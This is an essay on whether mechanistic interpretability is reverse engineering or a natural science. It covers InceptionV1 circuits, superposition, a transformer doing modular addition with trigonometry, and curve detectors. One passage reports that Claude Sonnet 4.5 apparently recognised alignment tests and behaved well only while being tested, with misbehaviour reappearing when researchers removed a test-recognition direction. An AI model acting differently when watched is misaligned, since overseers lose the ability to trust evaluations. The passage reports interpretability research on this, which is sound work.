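# Whether mechanistic interpretability is engineering or the discovery of natural laws

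## What is examined inside a neural network, and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Neural networks are the technology behind image recognition, chatbots and most other current AI, and for the most part nobody knows how they work. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) dates the field's early period to 2014–2020, when researchers mainly studied networks that process images. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, one of three companies where Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has done this research.

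Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, say the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. They call this reverse engineering. Other researchers describe much the same work as biology, or as a natural science in its own right, and some hope it will lead to general laws.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, in successive layers. For any given input each unit takes on a number, its activation. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last gives a score for each label the picture might deserve. A unit in between multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs zero if the total is negative. In symbols,

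$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is the constant. With a positive weight, activity in the earlier unit raises the later one; with a negative weight, it lowers it. The cut-off at zero looks like a detail, but without it a whole stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and a unit's response to a combination of things would never be more than the sum of its responses to each.

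Language models also have attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Here too, the weights are fixed once training ends, while the activations change with each input.

Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the layout of the layers), a dataset, an objective that measures the network's error on that dataset, and a rule for changing the weights. The standard rule is gradient descent,

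$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ denotes all the weights and constants at step $t$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and training repeats this many times.

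That rule does not refer to wheels, faces or grammar, so if a trained network has a part that responds to wheels, no engineer put it there. Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software, where a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. He credits Olah with saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares them to a plant or a bacterial colony, whose growers set the conditions but not the exact shape.

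Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, as Simon and colleagues point out. The usual term "black box" is therefore a little misleading. The difficulty is that there are billions of these numbers and no guide to what they mean.

### A car detector

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It described a neuron in one of the network's middle-to-late layers that responds to cars. The neuron's inputs include units in earlier layers that respond to wheels and windows. InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the picture (a convolution), so a connection between two units has a separate weight for each relative position. The car neuron responds to windows in the upper part of its grid and wheels in the lower part.

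Some invented numbers show how a neuron can approximate the rule "windows above and wheels below". Suppose the weight from the window unit is 2 in the upper half of the grid, the weight from the wheel unit is 2 in the lower half, all other weights are 0, and the constant is −3. A picture with windows above wheels, each at activation 1, gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the neuron fires. A bicycle, or a building with windows and no wheels, gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the cut-off turns into 0.

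In this example, "wheel", "window" and "car" are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. The features and the weights that connect them form a circuit. A claim to understand the circuit can be tested, because it implies predictions about what will happen to the car neuron if an experimenter changes the wheel weights. Olah and colleagues emphasise this, arguing that statements about a whole network's behaviour are hard to state precisely, whereas a statement about a small circuit can clearly turn out false.

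In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain it as a way for a layer to hold more features than it has neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, so it can hold the extra features if they overlap a little. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

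A network is harder to interpret when its neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, that single connection has to represent 25 relationships. This is why researchers usually define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case.

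With that definition, researchers know where to look for features but not what counts as one. In a June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah considers several candidate definitions and is satisfied with none. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words rules out any feature that people do not understand. If a feature is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Olah leans towards "whatever independent units the network's activity decomposes into" but admits that this is fuzzy. This matters for the prospect of laws because, in a general statement about features, the word must refer to the same sort of thing in every network.

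### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues built their essay around three claims, which later arguments about the field keep returning to:

1. **Features.** Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
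3. **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modeled their list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues knew this when they chose the precedent. They called their own claims speculative and thought a strong statement was worth making even if part of it failed.

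They also offered the claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice about how to think of them. As an empirical statement, "features are the fundamental units" is true or false whether or not it is useful, but it can be sound advice even if it is only roughly true, as long as people who follow it make progress. This makes the claims harder to refute than they look. If a critic finds a neuron with no describable meaning, or a computation that can't be divided into features, that weakens the empirical claim, but the advice may still be sound for all the cases where it works.

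Support for the claims was uneven from the start. Olah and colleagues had detailed evidence for meaningful features, from neurons that respond to curves, but by their own account they had only anecdotes for universality. They did not think circuits research would collapse if universality were false, but they saw that it determines what kind of research makes sense. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every network. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models, study those, and "hope they stop changing every year". Engineering could continue in the second case, with more work, but it is hard to see what a law about circuits would describe if every network had its own.

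### Programs, organisms and physics

Researchers compare their work to different things, and each comparison creates different expectations about the results. In a 2022 note, Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which means working out what the program does from its machine instructions when the readable source code is missing. The result is an account of one program. The weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, the activations to the computer's memory, and features to the program's variables. An instruction that adds 5 to something means little until the reader knows what that something is, so on this view finding the features is arguably the central task.

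*Zoom In* compares interpretability to cell biology instead, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, extend the comparison to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic sells. Just as evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles, simple training algorithms produce mechanisms that appear to be quite complex. Features correspond to cells in this comparison, although Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking this literally, because biologists know what a cell is and nobody is yet sure what a feature is. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, also looks to biology, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), but she prefers evolution to anatomy as a guide and would explain a model's parts by the history of its training. Biologists' results are typically descriptions of recurring structures, with exceptions.

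Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology, and they compare physics to "learning mechanics", their name for a mathematical theory of how networks change during training. They describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and more dependent on human judgement than on compact equations. They consider this natural for a field that deals with meanings, and they expect the two kinds of research to help each other.

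Sorting researchers into camps by the metaphors they use would be a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues titled their paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", but they state in its opening paragraph that their goal is to "reverse engineer" the model.

### Three questions under one "or"

Asking whether mechanistic interpretability is engineering or the discovery of natural laws combines three separate questions: what kind of thing a neural network is, why people study it, and what form their findings take.

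In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability "the strange science", a natural science whose objects are artificial, because people make them, and formal, because a network is a mathematical function. Physicists usually start from phenomena and work towards a formalism, whereas interpretability researchers start with the complete formalism, including every weight, and run experiments to understand it. The case for treating a network like a natural object is that it was grown. This is a good argument for studying networks by experiment, since researchers have no blueprint to consult. It is not by itself a reason to expect that two networks grown separately will be alike inside, and people did choose the architecture, the data and the objective.

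Researchers openly disagree about what the research is for. Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, so his interest in the inner workings is largely diagnostic. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, reported that the team had turned from complete reverse engineering towards whatever helps to make advanced AI safe. Its leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model, which was enough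 for their purpose but would be barely a start for someone trying to understand the model itself.

Finally, findings differ in scope, and some describe only one system. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas are part of the computation. When they swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They present such results as existence proofs about one model, and they suspect but do not guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. Other findings describe a type of mechanism. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then merges them in units that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases" and list it among the motifs, or recurring designs, that they found in InceptionV1 and other models.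 A law would have to hold across many systems and support claims about untested cases.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as the steam engine shows. It is an artefact that people built and improved for use, yet the effort to understand it helped to bring about thermodynamics, which, as Simon and colleagues note, went on to explain much more than the efficiency of engines. They cite the case as grounds for hope about neural networks, and it does show that studying a manufactured object can produce knowledge that applies beyond that object. It gives less support to the expectation that the laws will be about circuits. The limit that thermodynamics sets on an engine's efficiency depends on the temperatures between which the engine runs, not on the arrangement of its valves and pistons, so a mechanic still had to examine those parts to learn how a particular engine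 worked.

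## How far interpreting a network resembles reverse-engineering a machine

Reverse-engineering a machine means learning about it by examining the finished product. People use the term both for finding out how the machine works and for finding out what its designers intended. These two inquiries usually go together, but an investigator can pursue one without the other.

Software engineers have a standard definition of reverse engineering, which the philosopher Miłkowski takes from a 1990 paper by Chikofsky and Cross in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*. To reverse-engineer a system is to analyse it to identify its components and how they relate, and to represent it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. The definition doesn't require the system to have a designer or a purpose.

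Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, had the second inquiry in mind in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994). He defined reverse engineering as interpreting an existing artefact through "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". Hunt's commentary on the paper (2001) reproduces his example, in which Raytheon wants to make an electronic widget to compete with General Electric's. Raytheon's engineers buy several of GE's widgets, run them, X-ray them and take them apart. They ask why GE made the wires so heavy, and why it bothered with what looks like a double layer of insulation. They assume that each question has an answer, because GE's designers would not have added a part without a reason.

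Interpretability researchers can clearly attempt the first inquiry. The second is awkward from the start, because nobody chose the weights.

Miłkowski points out that Chikofsky and Cross's definition of reverse engineering covers any science that explains a complex system by its parts, so the claim that a field does reverse engineering in this sense is nearly trivial. He finds more substance in the stricter idea of re-engineering, where the investigator rebuilds the system in a new form. A rebuilt system that gives the same outputs by a different process only proves that there is another way to do the job. To explain the original, it must also reproduce the original's causal process.

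### The network as a compiled program

Olah's comparison of a network with a compiled program belongs to the first inquiry. Compiling usually discards the names that the programmer gave to things, so the investigator of a program starts with much the same gaps as the investigator of a network:

| Compiled program | Neural network | What the investigator has at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights | All of them, without labels |
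| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | A full description |
| Contents of memory as the program runs | Activations | Exact values for any input |
| Variables | Features | Neither their meanings nor the boundaries between them |

Olah uses the comparison to answer the "curse of dimensionality", a general objection to the idea that networks can be understood. The number of possible inputs to a function grows exponentially with the number of values that make up each input. If a network takes 100 numbers, and each can have ten values, there are $10^{100}$ possible inputs, too many for anyone to learn what the network does by checking each one.

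Researchers have ways around this, but Olah finds them limited. They can study toy networks with very few inputs. They can study how a large network behaves close to one particular input, which is roughly what people do when they mark the parts of a photograph that most affected its classification. Or they can consider only realistic inputs, which Olah himself once favoured. There are still far too many of these, because an arbitrary object could be entering the frame of almost any photograph from any side.

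Programmers also face too many possible inputs to test individually, and they get around this by reading the code. An instruction to add up 100 digits takes one line and covers all $10^{100}$ possible inputs. The weights of a network are likewise a finite description of what it does on every input, so a researcher who could read them would not need to go through the inputs.

This is a good argument that a manageable description may exist. It is a weaker argument that people can read that description, since the largest language models of 2022 already had hundreds of billions of weights. Olah replies that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people can often understand one eventually. But people wrote the operating system. They divided it into modules and gave each variable one purpose, and much of that order survives compilation even when the names don't. Olah accepts that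 interpretability should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program, and he warns against expecting a short explanation or a fixed procedure.

In Olah's account, a running program acts on one long stretch of memory, which the investigator has to divide into variables before asking what any of them means. This is often easy because most bytes represent a single thing. Programmers prefer this layout, and it is efficient because processors have operations that act on whole bytes. Olah sees a partial parallel in neural networks. The cut-off at zero applies to each neuron separately, which often makes it advantageous for a feature to line up with one neuron instead of spreading across many. Where that happens, the researcher can identify the variables with little extra work.

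Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah thinks that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but that a program whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be "terrifying". His view implies that interpreting a network resembles reverse-engineering a program only to the extent that researchers can find features, the network's equivalent of variables.

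### Decomposing, describing and validating

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give three steps for reverse-engineering that they think apply equally to an engine, a piece of software and a network. The investigator decomposes the object into simpler parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests the description. If the test fails, either the description was wrong or the investigator divided the object in the wrong places, and finding out which may take some work.

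Reverse engineering differs from concept-based interpretability in the order of its steps. In concept-based interpretability, researchers begin with a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, which is quicker if the network uses that concept. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape. A researcher who looked for a fish-shape detector might find one and still not learn that the model uses the anglers' fingers.

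An engine is fairly easy to take apart because its makers assembled it from separate pieces. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a network's obvious pieces are the wrong ones to divide it into. Single neurons and attention heads (the subunits of an attention layer) often respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may spread across several of them. The researcher therefore has to discover the parts as well as their functions.

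### A network that adds on a circle

The three steps have worked almost completely on at least one small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 51 comes after 50.

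There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all the unseen questions right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Memorised answers could not produce it, so the network must have learned some method of adding.

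Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained to add two numbers modulo 113 does so with trigonometric identities. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

The first set of weights, the embedding, turns each number $n$ into the pair $\cos(w_k n)$ and $\sin(w_k n)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The pair gives the position of a point on a circle, and adding one to $n$ moves the point $k/113$ of a full turn. The network does this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies.

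**Combining the angles.** Call the angles of the two numbers $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$. The attention layer and the neurons multiply and add the sines and cosines according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \cos x \sin y + \sin x \cos y$$

Since $x+y$ is the angle of $a+b$, the result is the position of $a+b$ on the circle.

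**Scoring the answers.** The last weights apply a third identity to compare that position with the position of each possible answer $c$, and add up the results for the five frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For $c = 17$ in the example, $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency.

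For $k = 14$, each unit adds about 44.6°. Without whole turns, 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, and the second gives 0.619. Together, these values place the sum at 38.2°, exactly where 17 lies.

One frequency would not be enough. Eight steps of 44.6° come to 356.8°, nearly a full turn, so at $k = 14$ the wrong answer 25 scores almost as well as 17. The other frequencies separate them. With the five weighted equally, which the network does not quite do, the scores are:

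| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Elegant explanations of a network are easy to invent, so the tests matter more than the explanation. Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had any noticeable strength. The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five key frequencies, and less than 0.55% was left over. The predicted sines and cosines of $a+b$ accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' output along those ten patterns. The formula for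 the scores, with only five fitted strengths, accounted for 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million scores.

The evidence so far shows only that the formula fits, and a formula can fit without describing what the network does. So Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the error significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies cut it by 70%. Letting through only the ten channels from the neurons halved the error. Blocking those ten and letting through everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal odds. The reductions are tiny in absolute terms, because the original error was only 0.00000024. The rise to 5.27 is large, and it is hard to see how it could happen if the network were adding in some other way.

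Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study how the network learned. At each stage of training, they measured how well it performed with only the frequencies the algorithm uses, and how well it performed without them. The circuit for adding formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while performance on unseen questions stayed flat. The sudden improvement came only afterwards, as the last stage of a gradual process, when the network lost its memorised answers. They could not predict when the improvement would come, and they had no general theory that would let them.

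Nanda and colleagues say in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. This is a slight overstatement, because a formula with a single frequency captured at least 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons but described the other 79 less well. Still, when they replaced those 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. This is re-engineering in Miłkowski's sense, at least for part of the network. The programmer's method of adding the numbers and subtracting 113 when necessary would give the same answers, but it would not explain how this network gets them.

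A more serious reservation is that this success may not carry over to other networks. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can run through all of them in moments. Olah lists studying toy networks like this as one way to avoid the curse of dimensionality. Nanda and colleagues also knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute, and the analysis still took a lot of manual effort. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments in which networks trained with other settings learned a different algorithm from the one Nanda's group found.

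### Asking why without a designer

The question of how the adding network works has a definite answer. Dennett's engineers would also want to ask some "why" questions about it, and the results for those are mixed.

The network stops relying on memorised answers because Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, and the trigonometric circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never made this switch. So the training procedure can supply something like a reason for a design, even though no designer considered it.

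Nothing in the task seems to explain why the network uses frequency 14 and not 15. If every number on the clock is multiplied by the same nonzero amount, all the sums stay correct but the frequencies change places, so no frequency is better suited to addition than another. The sixth frequency in the embedding is even odder, because the later parts of the network hardly seem to use it. An engineer at Raytheon who found a component like that in a GE widget would assume she had missed its purpose, but in a network it may not have one.

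Dennett would not have been troubled by the absence of a designer, because he thought that biology is the reverse engineering of natural systems. He noted that even people who take artefacts apart have to allow for historical accidents and improvised fixes. In an earlier essay, *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he went further and argued that an artefact's inventor is just another user, whose opinion about what it is for is only evidence. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Historians could not ask its makers what it was, but they concluded that it modelled the motions of the planets because the periods at which its wheels turn would have made it good at that. Likewise, if an object would have been a bad cherry-pitter, that counts against its being one. Dennett also considers robots whose design has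 changed in response to their surroundings, so that their own designers can no longer decipher it.

Some philosophers reject Dennett's account, citing evidence from psychology and archaeology that people do rely on a maker's intentions when they interpret artefacts. If these philosophers are right, interpretability researchers lack a resource that archaeologists have. On Dennett's account, researchers can proceed by asking what a part would be good for.

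Inferring a network's mechanism from what would be a good design requires care. The network that adds modulo 113 uses circles, not the programmer's method that most people would propose. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a case that researchers understood only in retrospect. Circles are a good solution for a device that consists of weighted sums and is penalised for large weights, but few people have useful intuitions about what is easy for such a device. Guesses about optimal design can therefore supply hypotheses, but researchers have to test them with ablations.

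Dennett saw a further difference between engineered things and evolved ones. Engineers cannot foresee every side effect of putting two subsystems together, so they insulate the subsystems from each other and give each a single function. Evolution has no foresight, and its products don't need to be intelligible. It produces huge numbers of poorly insulated designs, most of them hopeless, but occasionally an accidental interaction in one is useful. Evolved parts therefore often have several functions. Gradient descent has no foresight either, and neurons that respond to both cats and cars look like the same phenomenon. But a lack of foresight doesn't always lead to tangled designs, since most neurons in the adding network stick to one frequency.

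Unlike compiled programs, networks also never had source code that someone could in principle compare with a reverse engineer's account. Nanda and colleagues therefore had to rely heavily on interventions. Networks often lack a detailed specification as well. Every modular addition problem has a right answer, so anyone can tell a malfunction from normal operation. A language model's basic training objective is to predict the next piece of text, which is not enough to determine whether a surprising circuit is a fault, a clever trick or a leftover.

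### Building instead of taking apart

One response to the missing blueprint is to build systems from a blueprint instead. AI researchers sometimes contrast reverse engineering with this more ordinary kind of engineering. Deep learning lets people build advanced systems that they do not understand well, and reverse engineers try to understand them better. In the alternative, sometimes called "well-founded AI", people assemble systems from parts whose workings they understand. These systems can do less, so engineers try to make them more capable. As a gross simplification, the two approaches share the goal of systems that are capable and well understood, and researchers can pursue both.

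A programmer can write modular addition in one line of code, while working out how a trained network does it took months of research. For a system as capable as a language model, it is less clear whether designing it or interpreting a trained network would be the easier way to get a system people understand. A large program can have careful comments on every function and still contain bugs and interactions that its programmers never intended, so the builders of an advanced well-founded system would probably have to test and analyze it too. A complete account of a large network might be no easier to understand than that program. The obstacle in both cases is how much explanation a person can grasp, and designing the system does not obviously remove it. Some researchers combine the two approaches by training networks that are easier to interpret.

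### Whether an artefact can have a natural science

Nothing so far prevents reverse engineering from being science, and Dennett's view of biology practically requires it to be. But people make networks, and according to an old argument, made things need a different kind of science. Herbert Simon (1969), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, distinguished the natural sciences, which describe how things are, from sciences of the artificial, which deal with things people put together for some purpose and so also with how things ought to be. He thought people usually make artificial things without full forethought, so his account would still cover a network whose trigonometry nobody foresaw.

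Herbert Simon describes an artefact as an interface between an inner environment (its own material and organisation) and an outer environment (the surroundings in which it has to work). For example, a clock that can't withstand a ship's motion may still keep time at home. For the adding network, the outer environment is the arithmetic, which is enough to predict that a successful network will answer 17. The inner environment is the circles, which can't be deduced from the arithmetic alone.

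Artefacts can also surprise the people who made them. Herbert Simon described the early work on time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The designers had only fragments of theory, most of their systems turned out to have serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". Simon therefore regarded this research as the empirical study of how computers behave. Those machines had designers, specifications and source code, so evidently built things may need experiments too, although the case for studying networks by experiment often starts from the fact that they are grown and not built.

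Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "strange science" would still be a natural science, of objects both artificial and formal. The three adjectives deserve separate tests.

The word "natural" refers mainly to method. Interpretability researchers observe, conjecture and refute, and they are not primarily trying to prove theorems. If that is enough to make a field a natural science, the research on time-sharing was one too, and "natural" adds little to "empirical". Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a stronger point when they argue that researchers explain what they can see by positing things they cannot, and they compare features to subatomic particles. The five frequencies fit this description, since they are not visible in individual weights and appear only after a Fourier transform.

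Somebody had to choose that transform, however, and the choice can change the conclusion. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 instead of adding, and finds that it converts multiplication into addition. Under a transform suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out and the neurons fall into clean groups. Earlier researchers had used the ordinary transform, which suits addition, and found this kind of network spread over all frequencies. Their result suggested that multiplication used a different and less interpretable algorithm.

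The conversion uses exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, where only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. We can multiply 2 by 4 by adding their exponents to get 6 and looking up the sixth power, which is 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1.

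This supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that interpretability cannot be "a purely engineering affair, devoid of theory". Researchers bring theory to every network, even when they believe they are relying only on the data, and someone who didn't know the right algebra would have reported that this network was a mess. The result also suggests caution about such reports in general, because a network may look unreadable only because of the tools used to study it.

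Interpreting a network is only partly a formal exercise. Researchers can repeat any experiment on a network perfectly and intervene wherever they like, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could measure and manipulate each atom at will. Nanda and colleagues could also check all 12,769 inputs to their network, which is closer to verifying a finite piece of mathematics than to sampling nature. But the claim that the network adds by rotating points on circles is true only to within a few per cent, so, unlike with a theorem, someone has to judge whether that is close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision", and they add that people choose the scale according to what they want the explanation for.

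The biggest difficulty for anyone hoping to find laws is that neural networks are artificial. The delayed leap in test performance that Nanda and colleagues explained depends on their own training choices. It does not happen without weight decay, and it is not delayed if there is enough training data. This alone does not rule out natural science, since chemists study synthetic compounds too. But chemists can rely on the same laws of bonding in synthetic compounds as in natural ones. Sharkey and colleagues hope that AI systems will reveal "new laws of nature governing the mechanisms of minds", which would give interpretability researchers something similar to rely on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's thesis does not commit them to any such laws. They define mechanistic interpretability by its search for step-by-step causal explanations, which they contrast with other kinds, including explanation by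 general laws.

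## What justifies explaining a network by its parts and connections

A step-by-step explanation needs steps, and it isn't obvious that a trained network has any that a person would recognise. A useful explanation has to group the network's many multiplications and additions into parts that mean something. The case for expecting this to work has four premises:

1. A network has parts whose meanings people can identify.
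2. Once researchers know what the parts mean, they can read the connections between them.
3. Researchers can test a claim about a small circuit by changing its weights.
4. Researchers can build claims about the whole network out of claims about its circuits.

All four appear in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues defend the first three with examples from InceptionV1, but say only that the fourth seems possible "with sufficient effort".

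### Evidence that a part has a meaning

In 2020 researchers disagreed about the first premise. Some thought it almost trivial that neurons could be meaningful. Others believed that image networks relied mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot see, so an apparent dog detector might really detect fur. Neurons that seem to detect curves made a good test case. According to the follow-up article *Curve Detectors*, they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors most researchers already accepted, and artificial curves are easy to generate.

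The neurons in question belong to an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualisation. They adjusted an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the result was reliably a picture of curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. This rules out the possibility that the neuron responds to something else that merely accompanies curves in photographs.
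2. Dataset examples. The photographs that made the neuron fire strongly contained curves in the expected orientation, and those that made it fire moderately contained less perfect or slightly turned ones. This rules out the worry that the neuron behaves one way on artificial images and another way on ordinary pictures. It also makes a common second trigger unlikely.
3. Synthetic examples. They drew curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neuron fired only near its expected orientation, and it did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. It is therefore not a general detector of lines or edges.
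4. Joint tuning. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually fell silent and the neuron for the next orientation took over. Together the neurons cover all 360 degrees. This rules out the possibility that they are a miscellany of detectors for different things that happen to look curved.
5. Implementation. They read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights that lead into the neuron, and saw no sign of another cause of firing. Tests with images can only cover the images that someone thinks of trying, whereas the weights apply to every image, so this makes a large hidden trigger unlikely.
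6. Use. The later neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. The response to curves is therefore not a by-product that the rest of the network ignores.
7. Handwritten circuits. They set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and its neurons behaved much like the originals. A vague or badly incomplete account would not have produced working detectors. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the handmade neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

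None of these arguments would be convincing alone. For instance, only reading the weights shows that InceptionV1 uses the same procedure as the handmade copy. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even together, the arguments do not rule out a rare second kind of image that also makes the neurons fire.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed a stricter test, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. Under this test, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can make the network misrepresent the property. To test the last condition, an experimenter would insert the activations for a curve while the network processes a picture without one, and check whether the network behaves as if a curve were there. The seven arguments give good evidence that the activations carry information and some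 evidence that the network uses it, but none includes this experiment.

Olah and colleagues also found neurons they had not expected, which is a good answer to a sceptic who suspects that people find curve detectors because they expect to find them. One family responds to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other. This puzzled them until they realised that it helps to locate the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. They believe that most neurons, or at least most of the directions that matter, will turn out to be understandable in the same way. They base this belief on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons rather than on a survey. They also describe neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a major challenge to their programme.

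### Reading the connections

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors mostly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. The connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the two neurons respond to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. Pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along the arc therefore excite the later neuron. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the later neuron.

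A later detector that responds most to curves at a different angle also has much the same arc of weights, rotated to match. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise. People can see shapes in almost any grid of numbers, but we wouldn't expect an accidental shape to reappear at the correct angle in one neuron after another.

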